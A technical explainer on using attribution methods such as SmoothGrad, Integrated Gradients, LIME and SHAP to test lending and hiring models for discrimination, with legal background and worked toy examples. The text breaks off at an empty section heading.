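# Attribution methods as tests for discrimination in machine-learning models

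## What attribution scores are and what counts as discrimination

Attribution methods explain one output of a machine-learning model by giving each input a number, the attribution score, for its part in that output. The best-known methods are SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP. Researchers built them to make models easier to understand in general, but auditors now also use them to check whether a model discriminates by sex, race or another characteristic on which the law forbids or limits unequal treatment.

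In a typical case, a lender's model rejects a woman's loan application, and the woman, her lawyer, a regulator or the lender's own compliance staff asks whether her sex played a part. In 2019 critics alleged that a New York bank gave women lower credit limits and unfairly denied them accounts for a credit card it issued with a global technology company. New York's financial regulator reviewed underwriting data for nearly 400,000 residents and found no unlawful discrimination, according to the law firm Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021). Attribution methods are appealing because they seem to show whether sex played a part in a single applicant's result, directly from the model and without so much data.

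A model here is a function that a computer has fitted to past data. It takes in features, which are recorded facts about an applicant such as income, existing debt and zip code, and returns an output, such as a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the applicant is to repay. Suppose the lender approves applicants who score 60 or more, the rejected woman scored 57, and the average applicant scores 65. An attribution method might split her eight-point shortfall into +3 for income, −7 for debt and −4 for sex, though not every method produces scores that add up to the shortfall. The obvious reading is that her sex lowered her score by four points and lost her the loan, since 61 would have passed. The main dispute about using attributions as a test for discrimination is whether the numbers justify that reading.

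Scores like these explain one prediction. Specialists call such explanations local, and call descriptions of a model's overall logic global, for example that debt outweighs income across all applicants. The two are easy to confuse, which is risky because a model could ignore sex for nearly everyone but weigh it heavily for part-time workers. A ranking of features for the whole model would then hide how sex affected the prediction for one woman who works part-time, and her scores would be little guide to how the model treats anyone else.

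### What the law counts as discrimination

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids or limits unequal treatment. For American lenders, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lists race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance and the good-faith use of consumer-credit rights. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the act, allows a statistically sound scoring system to include age if it doesn't count against the elderly. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) forbids using any other item on the list as a variable. So an auditor of a lawful American credit-scoring model will usually find no attribution score for sex, and has to examine the features that might stand in for it.

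The law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and the EU's *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004), on equal treatment of men and women in goods and services, defines both. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of sex. A model that deducts points from women for being women does this. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral rule puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim justifies the rule and the means are appropriate and necessary. A lender that turns away all part-time workers would probably reject more women than men, and would then have to justify the rule. The corresponding American terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact.

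In the United States, the credit act no longer covers disparate impact under the CFPB rule of April 2026. Neutral criteria violate the act only when someone designs or applies them as proxies, intending to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued over the change in October. In the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, fourteen state attorneys general maintain that unjustified disparate impact remains unlawful under other federal and state laws.

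A proxy is a feature that is not itself protected but carries information about a protected attribute. Zip code is the standard example, because some American banks used to refuse loans to whole neighbourhoods and so to the racial groups living there, a practice known as redlining. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, show with a toy model how a computer can rediscover redlining unprompted. A prejudiced clerk sets interest rates by the rule

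rate = base − salary − race,

where race takes a positive value for White applicants, who therefore pay less. Someone then trains a model on the clerk's decisions but withholds race. Salary has no correlation with race in this example, while the wealth of the applicant's zip code has a correlation of *r*. The model learns

rate = base − salary − *r* × zip code.

Deleting the protected column is a poor safeguard because a model trained on a prejudiced clerk's decisions still reproduces the prejudice through zip code, to the extent that zip code predicts race.

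Real proxies are often less obvious than a zip code. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that the student lender Earnest had used a variable, the Cohort Default Rate, that led to disparate outcomes for borrowers in the state. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, the variable was the average rate of loan defaults associated with a particular college. It contains nothing about any applicant's race, and a lender could plausibly argue that it predicts repayment.

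### Measuring outcomes

The simplest statistical test compares approval rates. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) gives the example of a bank whose software lends to 30% of applicants under 40 and 40% of those over 40. The demographic parity gap, which is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes, is ten percentage points in this case.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue that comparing approval rates between groups is a seriously flawed measure of fairness. A lender can close the gap by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages match. And if the groups repay at different rates, even a model that predicted every repayment correctly would show a gap. They proposed two alternatives that depend on whether borrowers repay. Equal opportunity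 requires that, among people who would repay, the lender approves the same share of each group. Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would default.

These measures can disagree sharply. Recast as loans, the numbers in *Fairness Metrics* (2020) describe a lender that approves 70% of the good borrowers in one group but only 40% in the other, and 20% of the future defaulters in the first group against 40% in the second. That fails equal opportunity and equalized odds badly. Yet if half of each group would repay, the overall approval rates come to 45% and 40%, and the demographic parity gap is a mere five points. (There is a practical snag with the stricter measures too: a lender never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid.)

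All three measures require only the decisions, the outcomes and each person's group. Hardt and colleagues call such tests oblivious because they don't depend on the features or how the model combines them. They proved that two situations with different causal structures, one of which might strike people as fair and the other not, can produce identical statistics, in which case no oblivious test can distinguish them. This limitation is the best argument for examining the model itself.

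### The flip test

One way to examine it is to experiment. In a flip test the auditor changes only the protected attribute in an input and records how the output changes. The auditor resubmits the rejected woman's application with "male" in place of "female" and everything else the same. If the model now returns 65, the man gets the loan that the woman did not. (The flip moves her by eight points although her attribution score for sex was −4. There's no contradiction: the flip compares her with a man, and the attribution compared her with an average that mixes men and women.)

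Galhotra and colleagues turned this into a measure, the fraction of possible inputs for which changing the attribute changes the decision, and they show that it detects discrimination that approval rates miss. Suppose the bank's software favours one race in some applications and the other race in just as many. The approval rates are equal because the two biases cancel. Or suppose that it lends to a random 30% of one race and to the 30% of the other race with the most savings. The approval rates are again equal, though the software treats the two groups differently. The measure would detect the discrimination in both cases, because changing an applicant's race would change some decisions.

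The flip test has the opposite weakness. Software that uses only income and savings will never change its decision when an auditor flips age, but if older people have more of both, it will still lend to more of them. Amazon's software for choosing where to offer free same-day delivery did not explicitly use race, but its choices still followed racial lines. *FlipTest* (2019) offers a variant for such cases. Instead of editing one field, it maps each person to a counterpart in the other group using optimal transport, a mathematical technique that matches two populations so that the total difference between matched people is as small as possible. The counterpart can differ in income or occupation as well as sex, so the test can detect the effect of a proxy.

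Some models, such as chatbots, can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so some of their decisions will flip by chance rather than because of bias. *Instability Floors* (2026), which concerns medical agents built on language models, recommends reporting every flip rate next to the rate that noise alone produces. A flip rate no higher than the noise rate is evidence of neither bias nor fairness.

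### How an attribution audit works

Audits based on attribution scores mostly follow the same procedure, which Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, set out in three steps:

1. Compute attribution scores for many individuals in each group.
2. Aggregate the scores within each group, feature by feature.
3. Compare the groups.

Each step involves choices that can change the answer. The auditor must first choose whose predictions to explain. Papanikou and colleagues base this choice on the fairness measure. They use everyone the model approved for demographic parity, only those correctly approved for equal opportunity, and both those correctly and those wrongly approved for equalized odds. One of their experiments used Adult, a much-studied set of records on 48,842 people from a 1994 US census survey, where the task is to predict who earns more than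 $50,000. They explained the predictions for 100 people per group in each outcome category.

Averaging attribution scores within groups can hide evidence of discrimination. Suppose that sex contributes +4 points to every man's score and −4 to every woman's. The average absolute contribution is 4 for both groups, so sex looks equally important to everyone, while the signed averages of +4 and −4 show the difference. Papanikou and colleagues found nearly this pattern when they applied LIME to the Adult data. The absolute averages for men and women were almost the same, which hid the fact that sex mostly pushed women towards the unfavourable prediction. Signed averages can also hide effects. If a feature helps half the women and hurts the other half equally, its signed average for women is zero.

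Comparing attribution scores across groups requires a shared baseline, the reference input or set of inputs from which many methods measure contributions. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026), a study of credit decisions, explains why. Suppose two matched applicants have incomes of 60 and 62. Against a shared baseline of 50, their incomes contribute in proportion to 10 and 12. If the second applicant is given a baseline of 40 because her group earns less on average, her figure rises to 22. The model is the same in both cases, so the increase reflects only the difference between the two groups' incomes.

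Some auditors use a second model instead of comparing average attribution scores between groups. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) uses one to predict each person's protected attribute from the original model's attribution scores for the other features. If the predictions are better than chance, the attribution scores differ between the groups in some way, even if their averages are the same.

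### Three different questions

People who ask whether a model discriminates may have any of these questions in mind:

- Does the model use the protected attribute?
- Does using it change decisions?
- Do outcomes differ between groups?

The questions about use and about changed decisions bear mainly on direct discrimination. The question about outcomes bears on indirect discrimination, but a difference in outcomes isn't enough to establish it, because the rule that produced the difference may be justified. Grabowicz and colleagues cite graduate admissions at Berkeley, which admitted women less often than men. Women had applied to departments with lower admission rates, and the process was considered legal.

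An attribute can influence many scores but few decisions, because a difference of a few points matters only to applicants near the threshold. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that changing the three attributes it treated as protected flipped 8.0% of decisions in the Adult data. Someone had lost a favourable result because of those attributes in only 0.90% of decisions. The study also warns against treating a near miss as a sign of bias, because applicants can be close to the threshold for many reasons.

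Using a protected attribute does not always cause harm. *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (Ovchinnikov, 2022) reports that collecting protected attributes and including them in the model may reduce discrimination. An auditor who looked only for a non-zero score on sex would mark down a model that was fairer because it included that attribute.

Groups can also differ in their attributions but not in their outcomes, or the reverse. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) points out that when some features raise one group's outputs and others lower them, the differences may cancel, leaving a small gap in outputs despite a large gap in attributions. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) found the reverse in models that screen photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Maps of which parts of the image mattered were nearly alike across demographic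 groups, and the score for their consistency varied by only 0.03, but the models' sensitivity, meaning the share of diseased patients they caught, varied by 23%. This is probably partly because the study computed the consistency score only from images that the models had classified correctly, which excluded the patients whose disease they missed.

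## How gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP compute their scores

Each attribution method has its own definition of a feature's part in an output, and a model with two features is enough to show how far those definitions diverge. Suppose a lender scores applicants by the rule

score = min(1, income + 0.4 × sex),

where income runs from 0 to 1, sex is 1 for men and 0 for women, and min(1, …) means that no score can exceed 1. The rule gives every man a bonus of 0.4, or as much of it as fits under the cap. Anyone who reads the formula can see the direct discrimination in it. Auditors of real models rarely have that luxury, because the formula there may contain millions of fitted numbers.

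For a man with an income of 0.8, income and bonus add up to 1.2, which the cap reduces to 1. A woman with the same income scores 0.8, so the flip test gives 0.20. The attribution methods' scores for his sex range from 0 to 0.33, even though all of them are calculated correctly.

### Plain gradient

The gradient is the list of a model's slopes at one input. For each feature it records how fast the output changes when that feature moves by a tiny amount and the others stay where they are:

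score for feature i = ∂f/∂xᵢ at x,

where f is the model, x is the person's data and xᵢ is the value of feature i. The auditor has no settings to choose. Training a neural network already involves computing slopes, so standard software returns the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network. But the auditor needs the model itself, not just permission to submit applications and see the results. The model must also have useful slopes. Models built from decision trees don't, because their output jumps at certain thresholds and is flat in between.

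The man's total of 1.2 is well above the cap of 1. If the input for his sex changed from 1 to 0.99, the total would still be above 1 and his score would still be 1. The gradient is therefore 0 for both sex and income. For a woman with an income of 0.5, whose total is below the cap, the gradient is 0.4 for sex and 1 for income.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a one-feature version of this problem to argue against plain gradients. The model is 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which equals min(1, x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at 2 is 0. This is an example of saturation, where a feature has a large effect overall but none near the input.

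A gradient is also a rate per unit, so it depends on the scale the lender uses to record the data. If the lender recorded men as 100 instead of 1, and the rule multiplied sex by 0.004 to compensate, every applicant would get the same score as before, but the woman's gradient for sex would fall from 0.4 to 0.004.

### Gradient times input

Multiplying each slope by the feature's value removes the dependence on units:

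score for feature i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The idea of multiplying the gradient by the input comes from linear models, where a feature's coefficient times its value is exactly what the feature adds to the total. This method needs the same access to the model as the plain gradient.

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes an awkward side effect of the multiplication in images. If black pixels have the value 0, a black ball on a white background always gets a score of 0, even when the classifier correctly recognises it. In the lender's data women have the value 0, so every woman's score for sex is 0, whatever the model does with sex. If the lender swapped the codes, every man's score would be 0 instead. The man with an income of 0.8 gets 0 under either coding, because his slope is 0.

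### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues built SmoothGrad for image classifiers, where maps of the gradient tend to look speckled. They suspected that the slopes fluctuate sharply over tiny distances. To check, they changed a picture by an amount too small for a person to notice. The network still classified it correctly, but the slopes at a single pixel changed significantly along the way. An average over the neighbourhood, they reasoned, would mean more than the slope at any one point:

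score for feature i = (1/n) × Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ at (x + noise),

where the sum runs over n copies of the input, each with fresh random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Make n copies of the input and add noise to every feature.
2. Compute the gradient at each copy.
3. Average the gradients, feature by feature.

The user must choose the noise level σ and the number of noisy copies n. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the input range gave the best pictures, and that using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged by eye because they had no correct picture to compare against. That is a reasonable way to tune an illustration, but a noise level that gives a clear outline of a gazelle in a photo isn't necessarily right for a loan application.

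Suppose the auditor makes noisy copies of the man by adding noise with σ = 0.2 to both of his features. The slope for sex is 0.4 in copies whose total falls below 1, and 0 in the rest. The man's total is 1.2, and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √(1 + 0.4²) ≈ 0.215. The total has to drop by 0.2, or about 0.93 standard deviations, to reach 1, and it falls below 1 in 17.7% of copies. SmoothGrad's score for sex is the average slope, 0.177 × 0.4 ≈ 0.07. The score is above zero only because the noise moves some copies onto the sloping part of the model near the man.

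None of these copies describes a possible applicant. The noise turns the man's sex into a value such as 0.87 or 1.13, and half of the copies have values above 1. Images have a milder form of the problem, because a pixel can have a brightness between black and white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining speckle in SmoothGrad's pictures to copies whose pixels lie outside the valid range, and puts the share of this out-of-range noise at up to about 12.6%. When sex is coded as 0 or 1, all of the noise produces values absent from the training data.

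### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with saturation differently. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline b and collects the slopes on the way from there to the person:

score for feature i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at (b + α(x − b)) dα.

The integral is the average slope along the straight line between the two points, with α as the fraction of the distance covered. The steps are:

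1. Choose a baseline.
2. Place evenly spaced points on the line from the baseline to the input.
3. Compute the gradient at each point and average the slopes for each feature.
4. Multiply each average by the difference between the person's value and the baseline's.

For the man and a baseline of (0, 0), meaning no income and sex 0, the points on the line are (0.8α, α). The total is 0.8α + 0.4α = 1.2α, which reaches the cap when α = 5/6. The slope for sex is 0.4 up to that point and 0 afterwards, so its average is 5/6 × 0.4. Multiplying this by the difference in sex, which is 1, gives a score of 0.33 for sex. The score for income is 0.8 × 5/6 = 0.67.

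The two scores add up to 1, exactly the difference between the man's score and the baseline's. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this sum to see whether enough steps were used, and they found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought it within 5% of the right value. With 20 steps, the man's sex gets 0.32 and his income 0.64, a total of 0.96, so an auditor who wanted more precision would add steps.

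Choosing the baseline is harder. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an input that conveys a complete absence of signal and produces an output near zero, such as a black image. For the lender, (0, 0) produces an output of zero, but a sex of 0 means that the baseline applicant is a woman, not that sex is absent. The choice of baseline can affect whether the scores suggest discrimination. The method also needs the model's slopes, so it has the same difficulty with trees as the plain gradient.

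The path also passes through applicants who don't exist. Halfway along, the applicant has an income of 0.4 and a sex of 0.5. Sex is always 0 or 1 in the training data, so the data do little to determine what the model does in between, but the model's behavior there can change the attribution scores. Suppose another lender uses min(1, income + 0.4 × sex²). Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, both lenders give every real applicant the same score, but the integral for sex drops from 0.33 to 0.30. With sex to the tenth power, it drops to 0.24. The flip test gives 0.20 for all three models because it only uses sex values of 0 and 1.

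### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, wanted a method that works for any model, so it needs no slopes and no view of the model's internals. An auditor only has to submit inputs and record outputs. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complicated one in the region around a single input, and the coefficients of the simple model are the scores:

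choose g to minimise Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + complexity of g.

Here z is an altered copy of the input, z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which parts of the input the copy keeps, and g is the simple model. The weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
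2. Make many copies with randomly chosen parts removed.
3. Run the model on every copy and weight each result by the copy's closeness to the original.
4. Select at most K parts and fit the linear model to those.

LIME leaves the user to choose how to divide the input, what to put in place of a removed part, how many copies to make, how to measure distance, the width σ of the neighbourhood, and the number K of features in the explanation. The method is fairly quick. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

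They worked out the details for texts and images. For a table of applicants, the auditor has to decide what it means to remove an income. One option is to replace each removed value with 0. The man then has four possible copies, and the model gives them these scores:

| Copy | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| income and sex kept | 1 | 1 |
| income kept, sex removed | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| income removed, sex kept | 0.4 | 0.37 |
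| both removed | 0 | 0.14 |

Here D² is the number of removed features and σ = 1. Restoring the man's sex adds 0.2 if the copy keeps his income and 0.4 if it doesn't. A linear model has only one coefficient for sex, so the best fit is a weighted average of the two effects. Copies that resemble the man more closely get larger weights, so the effect at his real income counts for 73% and the effect at zero income for 27%. The score for sex is 0.73 × 0.2 + 0.27 × 0.4 ≈ 0.25.

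This calculation uses each copy once, sets no limit on the number of features, and fits a linear model with a constant term. The formula in the original paper has no constant, which would make the score 0.32. With the constant, the score would fall to 0.20, the same as in the flip test, if the neighbourhood were very narrow, and rise to 0.30 if it were very wide.

LIME can also add noise to the numbers instead of removing them, as *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) does in its experiments. If an auditor adds normally distributed noise and fits an ordinary line with a constant and no penalty, the coefficients approach SmoothGrad's average slopes as the number of copies grows, by a standard result about the normal distribution. With the same noise as before, LIME would then give the man's sex a score of 0.07. A feature's LIME score therefore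 means very little unless the auditor also reports how they made the copies.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. An auditor can at least measure the error of the linear fit and report it with the scores.

### SHAP

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players who contributed to it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied the rule to models, with features as the players, and named the result SHAP. The idea is to reveal the features one at a time, record how much the output moves when each one arrives, and average over all the orders in which they could arrive. Written as a formula, this is

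score for feature i = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, d is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the features in S come before i.

If unknown features are set to their values in the baseline (0, 0), v has the same four values as in the LIME example: 0 with neither feature known, 0.8 with only income, 0.4 with only sex, and 1 with both. Adding sex first raises the output from 0 to 0.4, a contribution of 0.4. Adding it second raises the output from 0.8 to 1, a contribution of 0.2. The score for sex is the average, 0.30. Income contributes 0.8 if added first and 0.6 if added second, so its score is 0.70, and the two scores again add up to 1.

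The number of sets doubles with every feature. Twenty features require about a million values of v, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit for exact calculation at around that number. Lundberg and Lee's answer was KernelSHAP, which estimates the scores from a sample of sets. It is a form of LIME with particular weights:

weight of a copy that keeps k of the d features = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)],

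where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. The weight is infinite when a copy keeps everything or nothing, which forces the line to pass exactly through the person's own output and the baseline's. In the man's case, that makes the two scores add up to 1. The copy with only his income suggests 0.8 for income, and the copy with only his sex suggests 0.4 for sex. The fit takes 0.1 off each, and sex ends up with 0.30. LIME's own weights, as Lundberg and Lee point out, are a matter of rough judgement and don't in general produce Shapley's values.

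KernelSHAP, like LIME, only requires the ability to run the model. TreeSHAP, a faster, exact algorithm for decision trees, also requires access to the structure of the trees.

### Two versions of SHAP

A single baseline is the simplest way to fill in an unknown feature, but most users of SHAP average over real people from a background dataset. They can do so in two ways. Interventional SHAP draws the missing values from the whole dataset, regardless of what is known about the person. Conditional SHAP draws them only from people who share the known values:

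interventional: v(S) = average of f(known values, other values from anyone)

conditional: v(S) = average of f over people with the same known values

Suppose half of the lender's applicants are men with an income of 0.8 and half are women with an income of 0.6. The average score is 0.8, and the man's score of 1 is 0.2 above it. The two versions divide that difference as follows.

| What is known about the man | Interventional v | Conditional v |
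|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| income is 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| sex is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score for sex** | **0.15** | **0.10** |
| **Score for income** | **0.05** | **0.10** |

The two versions differ in the second row. In the interventional version, an applicant with an income of 0.8 might be a man who scores 1 or an imaginary woman who scores 0.8. In the conditional version, the applicant must be a man, because no woman in the data has that income. Income already reveals his sex, so sex adds nothing to the score when it is added after income.

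Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP as the conditional version. It is difficult to compute, so they approximated it by assuming that the features are independent, which gives the interventional version. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that other researchers were wrong to try to improve on the approximation, because the interventional version is the right definition. In their example, two features always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model outputs the value of the first. For an input of (1, 1), conditional SHAP gives each feature 0.25, even though the model never uses the second. Interventional SHAP gives the second feature 0.

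The disagreement is about what the score is for. Janzing and colleagues want to know what would happen to the output if someone changed an input to the algorithm, so how features go together in the outside world is irrelevant. On this view it doesn't matter that the imaginary woman with an income of 0.8 is missing from the data, since the model will still return an output for her. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) warn in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that conditional SHAP could lead a fairness auditor to conclude that a model uses a forbidden feature when it doesn't. In a simple model that they trained to predict the progression of diabetes, seven of the ten features had no effect on the output, but conditional SHAP gave all seven non-zero scores. Their case is stronger on the narrow question of whether a model uses the protected attribute.

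The conditional version also has a practical problem. If nobody else in the data has exactly the same income as a person, the group of people "with the same known values" contains only that person. Sundararajan and Najmi show that when this is true of every feature, all features get equal scores, whatever the model does. To avoid this, an auditor has to count people with similar incomes as matches, and must also choose how similar the incomes have to be.

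The interventional version is simpler, but it can combine one applicant's age of 22 with another's thirty years of employment, and the model's output for such an impossible person may be close to arbitrary. Software doesn't always make it obvious which version is in use. TreeSHAP, for instance, offers both an interventional mode and one that approximates conditional averages from the splits in the trees, and Sarpong and Commey note that the two give different scores when features are correlated.

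### Completeness and linearity

Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that none of the experimental tests they considered could distinguish a flaw in an attribution method from a flaw in the model or from unnatural test data. They therefore started with properties that a good method should have and looked for methods that had them.

Completeness means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline, or minus the average output if the baseline is a set of people. Integrated Gradients and both versions of SHAP have this property, but the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and LIME don't. For the man, the difference is 1, but the plain gradient scores add up to 0 and the LIME scores of 0.65 and 0.25 add up to 0.9.

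The original Integrated Gradients paper stated that completeness holds for almost any model without sudden jumps, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that later work disproved so broad a claim. Completeness holds if the model is smooth, or if its steepness has a limit and the path doesn't run along a kink, where the slope is undefined. The man's path crosses the kink at the cap at only one point, so completeness still holds for him.

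Linearity, as Bilodeau and colleagues use the term, concerns models that are sums of one-feature functions, with no interaction between the features. In such a model each feature's score must depend only on that feature's own function, its value and its baseline. Without the cap, the lender's rule would be a model of this kind: income + 0.4 × sex. (Sundararajan and colleagues use the word for a related property, that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores.)

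Interventional SHAP and Integrated Gradients are linear. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad are too, because the slope of a sum with respect to sex depends only on the part that contains sex. LIME isn't linear in general. If a user limits the explanation to five features, a change in the effect of income can remove sex from the list and set its score to 0.

Conditional SHAP also fails in the previous example with two groups of applicants. Under the uncapped rule, it gives the man's sex a score of 0.15. If the lender doubles the weight on income but keeps the bonus for men unchanged, the score for sex rises to 0.20, because income and sex are correlated in the data and conditional SHAP divides their joint effect between them. Interventional SHAP gives 0.20 in both cases.

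| Method | Access needed | Main settings | Complete | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slopes | none | no | yes |
| Gradient times input | slopes | which value is coded 0 | no | yes |
| SmoothGrad | slopes | noise level, number of copies | no | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | slopes | baseline, number of steps | yes | yes |
| LIME | outputs | removal rule, copies, distance, width, K | no | not in general |
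| Interventional SHAP | outputs | baseline or background data | yes | yes |
| Conditional SHAP | outputs and data on how features go together | how to find similar people | yes | no |

Proponents often cite mathematical uniqueness in favour of SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with a short list of desirable properties, including completeness. But the proof takes the function v as given, and Sundararajan and Najmi object that different choices of v lead to very different scores, each unique for its own v. The original uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients had counterexamples. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since proved that the method is the only one in a certain class to satisfy each of several other sets of properties. Uniqueness results show an auditor which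 method follows from which assumptions, but not whether those assumptions suit an inquiry into discrimination.

### Why the answers differ

The man's sex adds 0.4 per unit to the model's output below the cap and nothing above it. Each method measures this effect over some region of the model's inputs, and the score it produces is 0.4 multiplied by the share of that region below the cap.

| Method | Where it measures the effect of sex | Share below the cap | Score |
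|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | at the man himself | 0% | 0 |
| SmoothGrad (σ = 0.2) | in a cloud around him | 18% | 0.07 |
| Flip test | from woman to man at income 0.8 | 50% | 0.20 |
| LIME (removed values set to 0) | from woman to man at incomes 0.8 and 0, mostly 0.8 | 63% | 0.25 |
| SHAP (baseline 0, 0) | from woman to man at incomes 0.8 and 0, equally | 75% | 0.30 |
| Integrated Gradients (baseline 0, 0) | on the line from (0, 0) to the man | 83% | 0.33 |

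Without the cap, every share would be 100% and all six rows would be 0.40. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that these two methods always give the same scores when a model is a sum of smooth one-feature functions. They also agree when features are simply multiplied together. Caps, minimums and maximums are among the operations that make their scores differ, and neural networks are commonly built from such operations.

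SHAP and Integrated Gradients both compare the baseline with the man, but they change the features between them differently. If income is one side of a rectangle and sex is the other, the baseline and the man are at opposite corners. SHAP changes one feature at a time, following the edges once with income first and once with sex first, and averages the results. Integrated Gradients changes both features together, along the diagonal. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that dividing each feature's change into many tiny steps and applying Shapley's rule to the steps would bring SHAP's scores to those of Integrated Gradients, provided the model is smooth.

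It's hard to say whether Integrated Gradients or Shapley's rule is better. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 for both and an input of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, which is the smaller and so determines the output. Shapley's rule gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one result over the other somewhat subjective. An auditor may still have a practical reason to choose Shapley's rule. Feng and colleagues, who worked on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, recommend it with a single baseline because it also works for decision trees.

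The flip test's result differs from those of SHAP and Integrated Gradients because it compares the man with a woman who earns the same, while the other two methods, with the baseline used here, compare him with a woman who earns nothing. If the baseline were a woman with an income of 0.8, she and the man would differ only in sex, and by completeness both methods would attribute the whole gap of 0.20 to sex.

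### Scores for words

A language model that screens job applications has no column for sex. It reads words such as "she" or a first name, and it turns each word, or fragment of a word, into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them. Gradient methods produce a score for every number in the list. An auditor who wants a single score per word has to combine them, and two common ways of doing so are the mean and the L2 norm:

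mean = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ) / m

L2 norm = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₘ²)

where a₁ to aₘ are the scores for the m numbers in one word's embedding. The choice can reverse a finding. Suppose, with embeddings of only three numbers, that the scores are 0.30, −0.20 and −0.10 for "she", and 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03 for "engineer".

| Word | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| she | 0 | 0.37 |
| engineer | 0.04 | 0.07 |

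By the mean, "she" played no part in the output. By the L2 norm, it mattered five times as much as "engineer".

The mean keeps the sign, so an auditor can see whether a word such as "she" raised or lowered the applicant's result. With Integrated Gradients it also preserves completeness, since multiplying each word's mean by m and adding the results gives the difference in output from the baseline. A mean of 0 can hide large effects that cancel, but with Integrated Gradients it does show that the word's contributions along the path sum to zero. The L2 norm is never negative, so it can show that the model responds strongly to a word's embedding but not in which direction, and the sum of the norms across words has no particular meaning.

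Integrated Gradients also needs a baseline for text, and Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros. They admit that this isn't a valid input, since no word has that embedding, but argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. The points between the baseline and the embedding of "she" don't correspond to words either, much as a sex of 0.5 doesn't correspond to a person. Even so, the scores can reveal odd behaviour. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that sorted questions by the type of answer required, and found that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

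LIME avoids embeddings by deleting whole words from copies of the text and recording how the output changes, and SHAP can work the same way. This gives each word one signed score directly. The copies are incomplete sentences, however, and deleting "she" from a reference letter doesn't make the letter describe a man, particularly if "her" and a woman's first name are still there.

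## What a score on a protected attribute does and does not show

An auditor can't conclude from a score of −4 for a woman's sex that the model discriminates against her, or from a score of 0 that it doesn't, even if the method has calculated the score exactly. The reason is easiest to see in models small enough to work through by hand.

### The baseline as a comparator

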